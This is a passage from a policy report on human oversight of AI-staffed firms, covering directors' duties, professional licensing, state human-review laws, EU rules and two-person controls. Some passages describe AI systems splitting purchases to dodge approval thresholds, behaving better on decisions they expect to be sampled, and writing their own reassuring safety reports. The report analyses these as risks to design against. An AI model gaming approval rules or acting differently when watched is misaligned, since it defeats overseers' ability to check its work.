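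*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026. Matera expects courts to tolerate errors by an AI monitoring system if directors made a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise it. An AI-staffed organization could produce monthly safety reports for its board at almost no cost, and these would probably satisfy a court, but directors would learn little from them if the system that did the work also wrote the reports.

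### A forty-minute meeting

Suppose the board of a Delaware company is deciding whether to buy a smaller competitor for $400 million in cash. The chief financial officer presents a valuation written by an AI system, and the directors talk for forty minutes and vote unanimously to buy. Two years later the acquired business is worth half the price, and a shareholder sues.

The board may not have had to decide this itself. A cash purchase of another company's shares does not usually need a vote of the buyer's shareholders, so the directors could have left it to a committee. In Germany, the whole management board would have to decide on a purchase large enough to change the company's strategy.

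On whether the directors were informed, a judge would care less about the forty minutes than about how they used them. Had the directors received the valuation in advance, and did anyone test it? One simple method values a business as

C / (r − g),

where C is next year's cash flow, r the return that investors require and g the rate at which the cash flow grows. With C at $20 million, r at 9% and g at 4%, the answer is $400 million. If g is 3%, it is $333 million. One percentage point of growth therefore accounts for a sixth of the price, and a director can ask where the 4% came from without knowing anything about AI.

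The directors would also say that they relied on an officer. If the financial officer had checked the figures, that would be a good defense. If the officer had forwarded the report unread, directors who had no reason to suspect this would probably keep their protection, but the officer would risk liability. If the AI system had sent the valuation to the directors with no human presenting it, they could not easily use section 141(e). That alone would not make them liable, because the shareholder would still have to prove gross negligence.

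The duty to monitor would hardly apply, because Delaware courts enforce it mainly when a company breaks the law, and overpaying for a competitor is legal.

The board would therefore probably win. If the directors had no conflict of interest and there was some sign that they had prepared, the business judgment rule would keep the judge from considering the price. Even if none of them had read the valuation or asked about the 4%, an exculpation clause would block damages unless the shareholder could show bad faith. The clause would not protect the financial officer from a suit on the company's behalf, so that employee has more reason than any director to check the AI system's work.

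The same meeting would be riskier for directors in Sydney. ASIC can sue them itself and need only prove ordinary carelessness. To use Australia's business judgment rule as a defense, directors must show that they made a conscious decision and rationally believed in it. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted an AI system's recommendation could show this.

### How much attention the duties compel

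A 2026 Australian case, *ASIC v Bekier*, suggests that directors can do little to question management and still avoid liability, even under the stricter law. ASIC sued the executives and board of Star Entertainment, a casino company, over its handling of money-laundering risks. The papers for board meetings ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes beforehand, according to Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board*. The board's minutes did not show directors asking managers hard questions. The court found against the chief executive and the chief legal officer but cleared all seven non-executive directors. The directors were entitled to expect the executives to raise serious problems, even though some of the relevant facts were in appendices to the board's own papers, as Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* notes.

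Justice Lee also refused to judge the directors by what they would have learned if they had asked more questions. That is fair to directors who had no reason for suspicion, but it rewards a lack of curiosity, because a director who never looks into how an AI system reaches its conclusions is less likely to discover a fact that would create a duty to act. Montagnani and Passador (2026) warn that without real engagement by directors, the business judgment rule could protect abdication.

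Directors have a duty to be informed, and Helleringer and Möslein (2025) argue in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* that as AI becomes cheaper and more accurate, a board that decides without it may no longer count as reasonably informed. As an example, they credit data-driven marketing at Coca-Cola with a 189% rise in sales, which can't be true of the whole company because its sales have not nearly tripled. But their legal argument doesn't depend on that example, and AI has improved a great deal since they wrote. They admit that people tend to rely fully on AI advice when a question involves many numbers, as a valuation does. Bell thinks that a duty to consult every possible source would go too far, and that boards should instead ask whether their information is sufficient and reliable.

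Justice Lee thought AI could help directors with oversized board papers, provided that the board adopts a formal policy and directors still read the material. Courts would find it hard to check whether directors had read it, because they judge attention mostly from minutes and other records, and a director who has not read the papers can still ask penetrating questions written by AI. But AI use also leaves records. In a Delaware case about a $250 million payment, the chief executive of the games company Krafton had asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying and followed most of its advice. He deleted the chats, but the court still learned of them. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) reports that the court found a breach of contract and reinstated the executive he had removed. The case did not concern directors' duties, but similar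 logs could show whether a director had questioned a valuation or only asked for a summary.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these duties make it unlikely that E, the chance that the superior is informed, falls to zero on a merger or a set of accounts. They help much less with the thousands of decisions that never reach the board, and they don't limit how many decisions one director may oversee. As a modest improvement, Bell suggests that boards make managers disclose when and how they used AI in a report and what they did to verify the result. A director with forty minutes would then at least know which figures no human had checked.

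## What happens when work is reserved for licensed professionals?

In most industries, an adult can become a company director without any training or exam. Doctors, lawyers and engineers need a license, which usually takes years of study and an exam. A statute defines the reserved work, such as treating patients, and lets only license holders do it. A licensing board, made up mostly of members of the profession, can suspend or expel license holders for bad work, and a prosecutor can charge anyone who does the work without a license.

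### Legal advice from software

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes two Illinois laws that restrict who may do legal work. One dates from the 1800s and bars unlicensed people from practicing law. In an 1841 case under that law, the state's supreme court rejected a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent and described the rule as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The other, from 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services. People may still represent themselves.

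Software makers have mostly stayed in business despite such rules. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and contracts, as unauthorized practice of law. The legislature quickly exempted software that carries a clear notice that it can't replace a lawyer, and an appeals court then lifted the ban. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, settled a long dispute with North Carolina's bar in 2015, partly by agreeing to have a local lawyer review its templates. The lawyer did not have to review customers' finished documents, so one template review could cover thousands of uses.

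A federal case in Chicago may test how licensing rules apply to AI. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She allegedly asked ChatGPT whether he had "gaslit" her, fired her lawyers when it agreed, and used it to write more than 60 court filings. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, among other things, in *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*.

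Kalish thinks a friend who gave the same help would plainly have broken the law. He also thinks the 1917 law fits OpenAI better, but the insurer did not invoke it. If the judge decides that only a human can "practice" law, the older statute will apply to unlicensed people but not to software. A ruling the other way would affect many people who can't afford a lawyer. Two studies Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves.

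### Who may own a law firm

Most states also bar non-lawyers from owning law firms or sharing their fees, because investors might push lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) describes how two states relaxed these rules. Arizona dropped the ownership rule and licenses investor-owned firms. Utah created a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which a firm can get a waiver of the ownership rule, the unauthorized-practice rule or both. Software could therefore give legal advice in the sandbox. Arizona's program grew from 19 firms in 2022 to 136 in April 2025. Utah's shrank from 39 to 11 after regulators narrowed it, and it never attracted the kinds of technology regulators had hoped for.

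The evidence on harm is mixed. The Stanford researchers counted 20 complaints in Utah, or about one for every 5,869 services. But LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) reports that the newspaper found more than a dozen Arizona licensees accused of harming clients or breaking consumer law, only two of whom had received even mild discipline. The researchers relied on official records, while the reporters interviewed clients and read court files. Official counts probably miss much of the harm, since clients often can't tell when legal work is bad. But as one of the researchers replied, nobody has shown that investor-owned firms harm clients more often than ordinary firms do.

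Arizona also has the closest thing to a compulsory human officer. Every investor-owned firm must have a "compliance lawyer". The Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2025-227* (2025) requires this lawyer to have decision-making authority in the firm, supervise it "independently and actively", audit it twice a year and report serious breaches to the state bar. One lawyer may do this for at most three firms, a limit that a law requiring human directors could easily copy. But firms choose their own compliance lawyers, and the court has little capacity to check on them. The chief justice told the newspaper, "It's unrealistic to think that we can monitor people all the time."

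### Doctors who own a practice on paper

Many states have a similar rule for medicine, the ban on the "corporate practice of medicine". Only a human can hold a medical license, so a company may not practice medicine. In stricter states, it also may not employ doctors to practice. Hospitals are often exempt. The rule is meant to stop employers from interfering in treatment.

Investors get around this with a "friendly" professional corporation. A doctor forms the corporation and owns all its shares. The investors own a separate management company, which supplies the premises, equipment, office staff and billing for fees that can take most of the profit. Another contract restricts the doctor's right to sell the shares, and often lets the management company transfer them to a different doctor for a token price. The owner resembles a nominee director and may never see a patient at the practice.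 The doctors who do treat patients have their own licenses to protect, so they may still exercise independent judgment even when the owner does not. But the management company can influence how many patients they see and how long each visit lasts.

Courts sometimes consider who controls a practice, not just who owns it on paper. Andrew Carothers, a radiologist, was the sole owner of a New York scanning practice, but a jury found that people who were not doctors controlled it. In 2019 the state's highest court held that insurers could therefore refuse to pay the practice's bills. Insurers have the money and motive to investigate, which licensing boards often lack. Oregon went further in 2025, with a law that restricts a management company's owners and staff from also controlling the practice. The law also lists decisions that the company may not control, such as hiring doctors and setting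 the length of appointments. A firm that supplied a practice with AI systems for diagnosis, scheduling and billing could have much the same power as a management company, regardless of who owned the practice.

### The engineer's seal

A licensed engineer stamps and signs a design to certify it. American states generally require the engineer to have been in "responsible charge", which the profession's model law defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. An engineer who simply stamps a stranger's finished drawings breaks this rule even if the drawings are perfect. Licensing boards call this "plan stamping" and discipline engineers for it.

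The best-known case about an engineer's seal followed the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. A change to the steel rods holding up the walkways had doubled the load on a key connection, and nobody calculated whether the connection would hold. Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings but left the project to a colleague, Daniel Duncan. Missouri revoked both men's licenses. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988, ruling that delegating the work did not relieve Gillum of responsibility.

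In 1986 the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered the case of a chief engineer who sealed designs without reviewing them in detail. His firm had too many projects for him to check each one closely, and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found this unethical. An engineer who sealed the work of a thousand reliable AI agents without detailed review would have the same defense, and it should fail for the same reason.

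Responsible charge therefore limits how much one person can approve. It requires a high E, Aghion and Tirole's symbol for the chance that the superior is informed, while most rules require only a signature. Enforcement is weak because a seal looks the same whether the engineer spent a month or a minute on the design, and boards usually investigate only after a complaint or an accident.

### New laws that keep health decisions from AI

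Several states now apply the same method to AI. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) describes these laws as part of a wave of state bills on human review. Two of them cover prior authorization, in which a health insurer decides before treatment whether to pay for it.

| | What only a licensed person may do | What AI may still do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | Refuse care as medically unnecessary | Approve requests, do paperwork, look for fraud | In force since September 2025, for plans from January 2026 |
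| Washington SB 5395 | Refuse care as medically unnecessary | Approve requests, help with refusals | Mostly in force since June 2026 |
| Rhode Island S 2197 | Provide therapy, decide on treatment | Do paperwork, keep notes, track progress | In force since June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3702 | Assess patients, make nursing diagnoses, plan nursing care | Advise a nurse | Not enacted |

Texas has the strictest wording. Under the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems*, an insurer's reviewers may not use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". The definition includes systems that only suggest or recommend, so a doctor who follows an AI recommendation to refuse care may be breaking the law. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, the sponsor's stated aim was only to stop AI from being the "sole basis" for a refusal. In TAHP's *SB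 815* (2025), the state's health insurers objected that existing law already allowed only a licensed doctor to find care unnecessary. The bill did, however, give the insurance commissioner a new power to audit a reviewer's use of AI at any time.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) forbids AI only as the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care, but it also requires the clinician who makes the decision to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The refusal notice must give the credentials and specialty of whoever had "clinical oversight", but need not name them.

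Tina Orwall, the bill's sponsor, argued that only physicians should refuse care, because they have taken an oath to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). The oath is a good reason to trust a patient's own doctor, but a weaker one to trust a doctor who reviews claims for an insurer. The profession also had an interest in the law, and the state's medical association says it helped develop the bill (WSMA, 2026).

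The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed person conducts it. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or determine treatment plans. The therapist is responsible for clinical judgment, "but not for vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". This is fair to therapists, who can't inspect the software, but it gives them less reason to question it. The act sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, although a state agency may investigate other violations. Self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy are exempt, so a chatbot could avoid the act's rules by being labeled as self-help.

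The Illinois nursing bill would do the most to protect a professional's judgment. The House version, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804*, lists ten tasks that AI may not perform, though it could do two of them with a nurse's approval. Nurses would have to record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's output. Employers would have to train nurses in the system's known failures and show them the data behind its recommendations, and could not punish a nurse who refused in good faith to use it. But the House version died in March 2026, and the Senate version went back to committee in May, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

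Utah, by contrast, has let an AI system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes since January 2026, under a pilot program. The state's medical licensing board asked for the program to be suspended, but Utah's AI office refused, according to the health-care law firm Hooper Lundy. The office said the system was operating safely and that doctors oversaw the current phase. A legislature or agency that reserves an act for humans can later open it to AI, even if the profession objects.

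### Effects on prices and quality

The White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) reviewed the research and found that stricter licensing usually meant higher prices, often by 3% to 16%. Only 2 of the 12 studies it reviewed on quality found an improvement. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied people hiring home-repair workers through a website. Customers cared about prices and reviews but hardly at all about licenses. Stricter licensing did not make them more satisfied, though customers may be satisfied with work that is unsafe, such as dangerous wiring.

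The case for licensing is stronger where mistakes can kill. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that early American laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) found that in emergency departments for veterans, nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer than doctors' patients and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions, so the doctors' extra training seems to have mattered.

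These studies compare people with other people, so they can't show whether a licensed human improves on a good AI system. Patients and clients pay for the human's time even if the human adds nothing to quality. A legislature might accept that cost to keep people in control, but the research does not measure that benefit.

### Would a "human officer" have any of this?

A structural engineer can find a mistake in a bridge design because she has designed bridges. A law requiring an AI-staffed company to have a human chief executive would not ensure that the executive had comparable knowledge, and she might oversee purchasing, hiring and software without having done any of that work. Even the professions may struggle to keep this advantage if AI takes over the routine work that beginners learn from.

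Professionals also have more to lose. An engineer who loses her license can't take the same job at another firm. An officer who approves a bad decision may lose a job, but the company or its insurer will often pay any damages, and in most industries the officer can take a similar job elsewhere. An ordinary executive faces no real equivalent of Gillum's punishment, although courts can ban people from company office for serious misconduct.

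An engineer's code of ethics puts public safety above the employer's wishes, so she has grounds to refuse to seal an unsafe design. Corporate officers owe their duties mainly to the company. They must not break the law for it, but they usually have no professional duty to stop a lawful plan that would harm outsiders. A right to refuse means little if the employer can easily find someone else to sign. The friendly professional corporation fails because the management company can replace an owner who refuses. A replacement engineer, however, would have to take responsible charge of the design before sealing it.

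Finally, no board licenses company officers or inspects how they reach decisions. A legislature could create one, and Arizona's compliance lawyers offer a partial model. They have real authority in their firms, may serve only a limited number of firms and must report to an outside body. But Arizona could start with people who already had law licenses and could lose them. A license for supervising AI-staffed companies would need an exam, and nobody yet knows what skills it should test.

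## Which decisions should need a human's approval?

A licensing law reserves a whole kind of work, so every bridge design needs an engineer's seal. A rule on reserved decisions has to be more selective, because an AI-staffed organization may make far more decisions than people could ever look at. The number of full-time reviewers a firm needs is

N = D × p × t / H,

where D is the number of decisions a day, p the share that go to a human, t the time each review takes and H the length of a working day. Take a firm that makes a million automated decisions a day. If it sends 0.1% of them to people who spend ten minutes on each, it has 10,000 minutes of reviewing to do, which would fill an eight-hour day for about 21 people. At 1% it needs about 208 people, and at 100% almost 21,000.

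These figures are on the low side because they leave no time for breaks or holidays. A firm that runs seven days a week also needs 40% more reviewers if each works five days. A firm can also save money by cutting t. If a law raises the share of decisions that need approval from 0.1% to 1% and the firm keeps its 21 reviewers, each decision gets one minute. Humans then approve ten times as many decisions but know much less about each one.

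### Lists and thresholds

Legislators can name the decisions that need a human's approval, set a threshold for the money involved or the number of people affected, describe an effect such as danger to life, or tell each firm to classify its own decisions. Naming the decisions is the simplest. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including those in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

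A place on this list mainly affects how developers build a system, and does not mean that a human must approve each decision. The European Union's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The design must let them understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. An employer could meet all these conditions with one trained person watching a screen while the system turned down thousands of job applicants a day. Under the article, only certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data need humans to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

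Even these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for the Annex III uses on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for those uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to check compliance.

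Company law relies more on thresholds. Delaware requires a shareholder vote on a sale of substantially all of a company's assets, but the rule gives no percentage. In *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), a Delaware court held that a board needed no vote to sell an oil business with about a quarter of the company's assets. In *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), the same court required a vote on the sale of a unit with just over half. Lawyers have to guess about cases in between, but the vagueness makes the rule harder to evade, since a board that knew the limit was exactly half could sell 49% without a vote.

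A threshold can also be based on how many people a decision affects. The US federal WARN Act, for example, usually requires an employer with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice before closing a site where 50 or more would lose their jobs. The act requires only notice, but a legislature could require human approval at the same threshold.

Where a firm should set a money threshold depends on how good its reviewers are. Suppose a ten-minute review costs $10 and one decision in a thousand is wrong. The review pays for itself if

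0.001 × E × L > $10,

where E is the chance that the reviewer knows enough to catch the mistake and L is what the mistake would cost. With an E of 0.6, a review is worth paying for when a mistake would cost more than about $17,000. With an E of 0.05, the figure is $200,000. A firm that has let its experts go can therefore show, quite correctly, that reviewing most decisions is a waste of money.

The calculation leaves out anything without a price. "We cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI," said the union leader Lorena Gonzalez in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Her objection is to the practice itself and would hold even if the AI never made a mistake. If Gonzalez is right, a firm owes every person it fires a human decision, and checking a sample would not be enough.

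### Tests of effect

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that have legal consequences for a person or affect them about as seriously. The decision must also be "based solely on automated processing", words that Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* emphasizes. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in. Otherwise, Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains.

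The word "solely" suggests that an organization could easily avoid the rule by having a human sign the decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a similar issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score had been worked out, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

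The court was worried that firms could get around Article 22 if scoring were only a preparatory act, according to a passage that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes. People also have a right to an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. A bank could hardly have given that explanation when only SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated.

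In SCHUFA, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the court considered what actually determined the outcome. The case involved separate companies, but a court could apply the same reasoning within one firm, where an AI system recommends a decision and a manager signs it.

This would be difficult to prove. As Verfassungsblog explains, the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores, and a high rate of agreement with the scores can have two causes. A loan officer who follows the score 98% of the time may never open the files, or she may read them all and find that the score is nearly always right. To tell which, a regulator would need to know what else she looked at and whether she did better than the score in the 2% of cases where she overruled it.

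The test in Article 22 doesn't depend on whether a decision can be undone, which may matter more than the decision's size. If an AI system wrongly refuses a refund, a human can pay it next week, but nobody can recover a secret after the system has published it. Approval in advance is most useful for irreversible decisions, while complaints can deal with many of the others. California now requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). Customers often know when something has gone wrong, so their requests are an easy way to find the cases that need a human, except where they never hear of the decision.

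Danger to life is a good reason for human control, but it often leaves no time for approval. The switches that protect a power grid from a fault have to act in a fraction of a second, so people can approve the settings beforehand but not each action. Approving rules in advance also leaves people with fewer decisions to review. A bank that refuses everyone with a credit score below 600 makes one decision when it picks the cutoff and thousands more when it applies it. If humans had to approve only the cutoff, the bank would need hardly any reviewers, but this would not help an applicant whose score was based on someone else's debts.

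### Firms that sort their own decisions

The AI Act lets a company decide for itself that a system covered by Annex III poses no significant risk, for instance because the system does only a narrow procedural task. The company then avoids most of the duties for high-risk systems, but it must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and show it to national authorities if they ask. It must also register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to give, according to the law firm Steptoe. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it would not apply to a credit score like SCHUFA's.

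The amendments also rely on a maker's own account of AI in products. Such AI may be high-risk if it has a safety function, and whether it has one depends on the purpose its maker intended. AI that its maker intends only for convenience or better performance has no safety function.

A firm knows its own systems better than a legislature does, and it can reclassify a system within days of changing it. But it has to pay for every decision it calls important, which gives it a reason to call fewer of them important. The database is a partial check on this, because officials can pick exempt systems from it and ask for their paperwork.

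### What the human has to do

Laws also differ in what they require of the human. The bills that Khan surveyed use terms including "involvement", "oversight", "review", "meaningful review" and "affirmative review". Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice requires only some human involvement in critical decisions. Some bills only require companies to report whether a human took part. Others excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a human has reviewed the result, however briefly. This exemption could be worse than having no rule, because it rewards businesses for cursory reviews.

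Stronger bills let workers "reject, modify, and override" the machine's output. The original version of a New York bill would have given journalists this power over AI-generated content in their newsrooms. The most demanding bills require evidence from outside the system. A Washington bill would stop schools from disciplining students based on an algorithm's predictions unless a human had independently investigated.

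California's SB 947 began with similar wording but lost it before becoming law. Under an earlier version, according to a California Legislature analysis, an employer that relied mainly on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker would have needed a human to carry out "an independent investigation". The final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) weakened this duty. A human must "corroborate" the decision and may do so with the same data that the system used. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill's predecessor in 2025, partly over what he called "overly broad restrictions", HR Dive reported. He signed SB 947 on September 30, the day he approved several union-backed limits on workplace AI, according to Johnson (2026), *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

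Suppose a warehouse's system flags a worker for dismissal because her scanner recorded long idle periods. A reviewer can open the scanner log, see the same idle periods and confirm the decision, but an investigator who talked to her supervisor might have learned that the scanner was broken. Checking the same data can reveal faulty reasoning but usually not faulty data. Reviewers may also miss faulty reasoning. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, found that people choosing job candidates followed a biased AI's preferences about 90% of the time.

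The final law also dropped independent contractors, so it leaves out many of the drivers whom apps already manage. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the law sensibly requires the employer to prove that it did not "primarily" rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But the law doesn't define "primarily", and the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. Workers cannot sue under the law themselves, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. However, CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that the state's labor commissioner can order remedies such as reinstatement. The law applies from July 1, 2027.

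Another California bill, SB 1011, which covered AI in electricity and gas supply, focused more on the reviewers themselves. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, reviewers would have needed relevant expertise, enough time and data to evaluate an AI model's output, and "unimpeded authority" to reject it without adverse consequences to themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the expertise, time and data would have raised E, and the protection would have made refusal a real option. But the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file in May 2026 at Senator McNerney's request, and LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records no vote by the full Senate.

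SB 833 was stricter about when a human must act. It would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to appoint a human monitor to approve any action an AI system proposed before the system carried it out, according to GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026). The bill stalled in an Assembly committee in August 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) shows. Strict wording can become law when it covers a single kind of decision, as with Texas's ban on AI refusals of medical care, but a rule that covers every action soon requires more approvals than people can handle.

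### Splitting a large decision into small ones

Suppose a firm requires a human to approve every purchase over $100,000. An AI system that needs $1 million of machine parts could place eleven orders of about $91,000 each, and none would need approval. This could happen without anyone planning it. If the firm rates the system on how fast its orders go through, training could gradually favor small orders.

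The WARN Act deals with the same problem in layoffs. If an employer lays off several groups at one site within 90 days, and each group is too small to require notice, the layoffs count together unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. Courts sometimes add up linked sales in a similar way. In *Sharon Steel v. Chase Manhattan* (1982), a company had sold itself in pieces. The last buyer took everything that was left and claimed the benefit of a bond contract that covered any buyer of substantially all the company's assets. A federal appeals court rejected the claim after comparing the purchase with what the company had owned when it decided to sell everything.

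Any such rule has to define which decisions belong together. If the purchasing rule adds up orders by supplier, an AI system could avoid the approval requirement by splitting a purchase among eleven suppliers. If it adds up a year's orders from each supplier, a firm that buys $9,000 of packing tape a month will need a human to approve these routine orders. Adding up orders by project would work better, but in an AI-staffed firm an AI system would probably decide which project an order belonged to.

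Firms can also split a decision into stages. SCHUFA produced the score and the bank refused the loan, and the court responded by treating the score itself as a decision. Similarly, an AI system inside a firm might compare forty suppliers and present one to a manager for approval. The manager approves the purchase, but the system has already made the main choice by rejecting the other thirty-nine. A rule could require the system to present several suppliers and explain why it rejected the rest.

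A large change can happen without anyone making a large decision. Over a few years, an AI system might move a firm's purchases to a single supplier one order at a time, with a good reason for each. Adding up linked decisions would not reveal this change, because no plan links the orders. People would have to look at the totals, so a board could reserve for itself a regular decision on whether the firm may depend so heavily on one supplier.

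### Letting AI decide what is important

When an organization makes a million decisions a day, software has to do most of the sorting, as it already does for the people who review agents' transcripts at Anthropic. Suppose that 1,000 of those decisions are high-consequence and the software identifies 95% of them. People review those 950 and never see the other 50. The reviewers' record may look excellent because nobody counts those 50.

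If the same AI system makes decisions and also determines which ones need a human's approval, it will tend to get both wrong in the same cases. A system that mistakes an unusual contract for a routine renewal is likely to sign it and also label it routine. A separate system from another developer might catch some of these cases, though models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. Fixed rules are safer where they suit the decision. If every contract lasting more than five years goes to a human, the software only has to identify the contract's length correctly.

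Random sampling can reveal what the sorting misses. Suppose that 100 of the firm's million daily decisions are harmful in a way that the software never flags. A random sample of n decisions will contain at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

The firm needs to review about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. Twenty-one people doing 1,000 reviews a day between them would take a month, and about 3,000 harmful decisions would go through in that time. Two people doing 100 reviews a day between them would take 300 days, and about 30,000 harmful decisions would go through. Both estimates assume that reviewers recognize a harmful decision when they see one.

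Sampling is therefore a poor way to prevent rare disasters, but it can reveal that the sorting misses some decisions that need approval while there is still time to fix it. A firm could find more of these misses by sampling more heavily where it expects them, such as among orders just below the approval threshold, where purchases split to avoid approval would appear. It should also keep the selection secret until the decisions are final, because an AI system that could tell which decisions people would check might handle those more carefully than the rest.

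## When does requiring two people to approve an act prevent mistakes?

Some acts can do so much damage that organizations require two people to approve them. The second person can stop a colleague from doing something forbidden or catch an honest mistake. Experience in armed forces, banks and hospitals suggests that two-person rules are better at preventing misconduct than at catching mistakes.

### Two people at every nuclear weapon

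The US Air Force calls its rule the Two-Person Concept. Anywhere that someone could tamper with a nuclear weapon is a "no-lone zone", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an Air Force instruction that the service has since replaced, defined who could count as one of the two. Both had to pass a reliability screening program, complete nuclear safety training and know the safety requirements of the task. They also had to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Two people with only interim clearance could not form a team.

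A violation occurred as soon as a lone person had the *opportunity* to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened, so investigators did not have to prove intent. A team member could still go alone into a lavatory inside the zone, provided it gave no access to the weapon.

Locks and codes enforce the two-person rule for missile launches. Two officers in an underground launch center must both authenticate an order before starting a launch command, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023). They turn two keys too far apart for one person to reach both in time, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains. No person or team may have access to enough codes to launch a weapon. If only one launch center sends the command, a timer gives other centers at least 30 minutes to cancel it. Some warheads also have permissive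 action links, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes as devices that require a code before anyone can arm the weapon.

The rules allow one of the two officers to sleep on duty, but both must be awake in riskier conditions, such as when the container that holds the authentication codes is unlocked.

### Four eyes in banking, and two for a face

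Banks call two-person approval the four-eyes principle. One employee, the maker, enters a payment and another, the checker, releases it. The software blocks any single login from doing both, so a thief needs an accomplice or a second person's password. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for national bank supervisors, expects banks to have controls such as segregation of duties, dual control of assets and double signatures. EU law applies a similar idea to top management by requiring every bank to have at least two people who effectively direct its business.

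Supervisors also want the two people to have different jobs. At Barings, a British bank, Nick Leeson both traded in Singapore and ran the office that recorded the trades. Doing both jobs helped him hide losses of more than £800 million, which destroyed the bank in 1995. A separate record keeper would have had no trading losses of his own to hide.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will impose a two-person rule on systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities may also be exempt where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate, which could exclude many of the systems' main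 users.

The act's preamble suggests that an automatic log of the two verifications could be enough. A log can show that two people confirmed a match, but not how carefully they looked. Even if both look carefully, they will often compare the same blurry camera image with the same reference photo, so they may well make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of a second check

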